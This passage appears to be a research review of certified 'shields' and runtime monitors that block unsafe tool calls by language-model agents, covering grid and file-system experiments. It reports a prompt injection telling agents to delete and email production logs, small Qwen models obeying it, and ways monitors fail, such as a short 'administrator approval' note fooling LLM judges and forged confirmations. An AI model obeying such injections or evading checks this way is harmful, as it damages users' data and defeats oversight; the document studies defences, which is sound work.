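Baheri and Wei prove that an agent with a long memory can do no more harm than one that sees only the abstract state and the number of steps left. The calculation therefore covers language models that read a whole transcript, as well as agents that act at random or follow an attacker's instructions. Their main theorem is that, for a task of T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent that stays within the shield has a true risk of at most V_T(start). ProbGuard's sampling bounds, by comparison, apply only to the agent that produced the logs.

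An operator can therefore replace the language model without recomputing the certificate, as long as the tools, permissions, environment and definition of harm stay the same. If the logs cover the relevant rows, the gap between the bound and the true worst case shrinks as 1/√n, but it can grow linearly with the number of steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) criticises runtime monitors such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard for giving only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. The new certificate covers a whole task, but the tasks in the experiments lasted at most 16 steps.

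### Choosing which actions to forbid

A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of 0 but is useless. To find a better one, the program starts by permitting every action in every state, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound falls below the user's limit.

At each step, the method chooses the removal that adds the most safety for the least loss of usefulness. It measures an action's usefulness in a state by how often an agent pursuing the task would take it there, so actions the task never needs are removed first. It also favors removals that leave a route to the goal. Without these rules, the easiest way to make an agent safe is often to stop it from leaving its starting point.

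This greedy search always ends with a certified shield, but the shield may forbid more than necessary. In the worst case, it permits only HALT. The program can use the same logs to choose the shield and certify it, because its choice does not affect whether the confidence sets are all correct.

### The grid experiment

The first test environment was a 7-by-7 grid in which the agent travels between opposite corners and must avoid a 3-by-3 block in the middle. Each move slips with probability 0.16. The true probabilities are known, so Baheri and Wei could calculate the real worst case and compare it with the certificate. Without a shield, the worst possible agent reaches the block almost every time.

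With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 0.10, the certified risk was 0.072 and the true worst case was 0.009, so the bound was correct but eight times the true value. An adversary that always took the most dangerous permitted action reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. For the same shield, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

They also built new shields from 100 independent datasets of 2,500 episodes and another 100 of 12,000. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the limit in all 200 cases. At each size, this result implies with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of datasets would produce a false certificate, which is below the theorem's bound of 5%.

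However, to provide this guarantee, the shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden only 25.5% if the program could have used every sample instead of discarding the surplus.

### The file-system experiment

In the second environment, which is closer to a real agent's work, the agent has to make an authorised change to a file in a protected directory. It can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. Four predicates record whether it is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. Harm can occur in two ways. The agent can gain access to the protected directory before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send data out.

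A competent scripted agent produced 4,000 episodes of logs without taking either route, so the logs contain no accidents or near misses. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs, with a risk limit of 0.05 over 10 executed calls.

| How the shield treats the logs | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
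| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Uses robust confidence sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield that treated the estimates as exact assigned zero probability to every unseen hazard. It certified the system as perfectly safe, but an adversary caused harm every time. The robust shield stopped the adversary by forbidding 4 of the 96 pairs. A competent agent succeeded in 99% of episodes with any of the five shields.

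The robust shield forbids surprisingly little, given that most pairs were rare or absent in the logs. It can permit an unfamiliar action if none of the listed outcomes leads towards harm, so the engineer's lists may have mattered more here than the estimated probabilities. The certified risk, which rounds to zero, also suggests this, because any easy route to harm in the lists would have left some risk. Testing a sixth shield that used the lists but ignored the probabilities would have helped to check this.

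The method may also be hard to scale. With ten predicates and 20 types of action, there are up to 20,480 rows. The radius would rise only from 0.068 to 0.086, because the number of rows appears inside a logarithm. But collecting 4,000 samples of each row would take about 82 million logged steps, even if the agent visited every row equally often. A real agent visits a few rows constantly and most hardly ever, so the shield has to use worst-case assumptions for the rarely visited rows.

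### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0 and 1. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the software blocked it and asked the model again. It halted the task after four blocked calls in a row.

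39 of every 150 episodes included a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model will read. Such attacks work because a language model cannot reliably tell its developer's instructions from other input, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, a report on a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In these episodes, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

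| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
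| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. At temperature 0, the 7-billion-parameter model obeyed the injected instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the shield. When the shield was on, it blocked all 39 attempts to delete the logs and nothing else.

The 3-billion-parameter model did much better with the shield than without it. It tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the software refused, it got the confirmation. The smallest model at temperature 0 always began by trying to change permissions, which the shield forbade. It never completed the task, but every episode halted safely.

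These episodes vary less than their number suggests, because the attack was always the same and a model at temperature 0 gives the same reply to the same transcript. The models are also small and date from 2024. The theorem covers stronger models only if its assumptions hold, and a stronger model may be better at finding actions that the engineer didn't think of. Baheri and Wei designed the test environment themselves, and with only six tools it left few such actions to find.

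*NOMOS* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models. It tests the same compiled rules with Gemma-4-26B and Llama-3.3-70B on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a third-party benchmark. The rules reduced successful attacks to a similarly low level for both models. Attackers still diverted payments to people already on the user's list of payees, in 8 of 288 tests with Gemma and 11 of 140 with Llama, so the choice of model still matters for harmful actions that the rules permit.

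### Testing the Markov assumption

The certificate depends on the predicates capturing everything that affects what happens next. If they do, the previous abstract state should not help to predict the next one once the current state and action are known. Baheri and Wei test whether it does. They also measure η, the largest total difference between the outcome probabilities after different previous states, and compare it with the values they get by chance when they shuffle the data.

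| Environment | Rows tested | Rows that failed | Measured η | 95th percentile by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| File system | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| File system without the confirmation predicate | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Removing the confirmation predicate merges agents that have permission to proceed with agents that don't, much as the earlier merged chain no longer recorded who had read a private file. The test detected this, with four of seven rows failing.

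A pass means much less, because the test looks back only one step. It would miss the account that locks after three failed logins, since the abstract state looks the same after each failure. Looking further back requires more data. When Baheri and Wei also accounted for the previous action, none of the 160 grid rows had enough samples to test. In the file system without the confirmation predicate, failures fell from four to two, although the measured η rose to 0.63.

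Only 15 of the file system's 96 rows had enough data for the basic test. The shield allows for any probabilities, including history-dependent ones, in rows that fall short of their sample budget, so the lack of data is less of a problem than it seems. The danger is in the well-sampled rows, where the program relies on its estimates.

An engineer who adds a predicate after a failed test also needs new logs for the certificate. Otherwise the engineer would be using the same data to define the states and to estimate how safe they are.

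*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) similarly tests Markov chains of agents by checking whether a model that remembers two steps fits the logs better than one that remembers only one. It also checks whether the chain predicts how long runs take to succeed. All seven test systems passed, but they were controlled simulations, and tests on raw logs from coding and customer-service benchmarks are still to come. *ATLAS* (2026) instead learns extra states from differences in an agent's later behaviour, so the states can record relevant history without anyone choosing a predicate for it.

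If the environment is only approximately Markov, the certificate can still hold, but with a higher risk bound. An engineer declares a limit, η, on the total change that history can make to the outcome probabilities of any row. Baheri and Wei prove that this dependence on history adds at most T × η/2 to the certified risk over T steps. With 10 steps and an η of 0.08, the increase could be as high as 0.4, eight times the risk limit of 0.05.

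The measured 0.08 is well within the range expected from chance, so it isn't evidence that the file system depends on history. But the file system could still depend on history too much. Keeping the surcharge below 0.05 over 10 steps requires an η below 0.01. By the formula for the radius, measuring one row's probabilities to within 0.01 would take about 187,000 samples, and the engineer would need that many for each history.

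The added risk in the certificate is an upper limit, and the actual increase can be much lower. If the shield has blocked every listed route to harm, changing the probabilities of the remaining outcomes adds no risk. That may well be true of the file system, where the certified risk was about zero, but it would not be true of the grid, where the agent can enter the hazard by accident.

### Earlier shields

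The idea of a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and a rough finite model that must over-approximate what the environment can do. They treat safety as a game against the environment, and the shield forbids any action after which the environment could force a violation. For example, if a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to slow it down while there is still time to stop.

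Such a shield forbids any action that carries even a tiny risk, which can leave an agent with very few actions to choose from. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. This is more practical, but the small risks they permit can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that these shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

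They also prove that no shield can both keep risk within a limit and never interfere with an agent that already meets that limit. Suppose the environment sends an agent to room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has a button that always causes harm. The user accepts a risk of up to 0.5. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but an agent that would press both has a risk of 1. When an agent reaches for the button in A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in B. To keep the risk within the limit for an agent that would press both, the shield has to block at least one button, and so it interferes with the acceptable agent that would press only that one.

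*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent specify in advance how it divides its remaining risk between the possible next states. An agent that plans to press the button only in A would assign all its risk to A. The shield then permits every safe agent in the paper's model. A language model that proposes one tool call at a time doesn't specify this division, so the simpler table used by Baheri and Wei has to forbid some harmless behaviour.

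The two methods are otherwise similar. Both put confidence sets around the estimated probabilities and plan for the worst case within them. The main difference is that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw a chosen number of samples from a simulator for every state and action, while Baheri and Wei use logs of whatever the agent did. In tests on small games and a media-streaming task, shields that used the estimated probabilities directly often broke the safety limit when data were scarce, while the robust shields stayed within it.

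Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. They therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The lists of outcomes in Baheri and Wei's method serve the same purpose.

### What a filter can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a filter of this kind could enforce even if its model were perfect. It considers gates that approve or block each action before it happens. Even if the predicates are always correct, such a gate can enforce a rule without disturbing compliant agents only if every violation becomes definite at some point in the run. The gate can therefore enforce a daily limit on transfers, but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it would have to approve the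 payment before it was clear whether the confirmation would come.

In practice, many predicates are sometimes wrong. For instance, a developer might use a language model to judge whether an email contains personal data. When Ray added a 16-token note about administrator approval to the text that such judges read, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that more detailed rules can depend on parts of the log that an attacker can write to. In the file-system experiment, the agent obtained confirmation by reading. If an attacker could forge that confirmation, the predicate would become true and the shield would open the protected directory.

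Blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next. In one of Ray's tests, a gate prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when the gate was present. Baheri and Wei's theorem covers an agent that tries something else after a refusal, because that agent still acts within the shield.

Real agents also have far more than six tools. A coding agent can run any shell command, and a single script might read a secret, copy it and upload it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records what it does. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether marks the second as equally sensitive, because it may contain data from the first. This would catch an agent that copies a private file to a public folder and emails the copy. Tether keeps a command's effects only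 if they comply with the policy.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, Sistla and colleagues' system blocked every attack within its scope and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. It also excludes attacks through databases or background programs that the system cannot trace in detail, although it can block all access to these. Unlike Baheri and Wei, Sistla and colleagues estimate no probabilities. Their guarantee comes from over-approximating each command's effects, so it does not depend on the language model.

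Some violations cannot be seen in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when the appointment is a confidential job interview. Each offer is harmless on its own, but the choice of day reveals the reason. The paper proves that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions when judging them separately, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. Because neither run enters an unsafe state, a shield cannot forbid the leak without also forbidding harmless offers.
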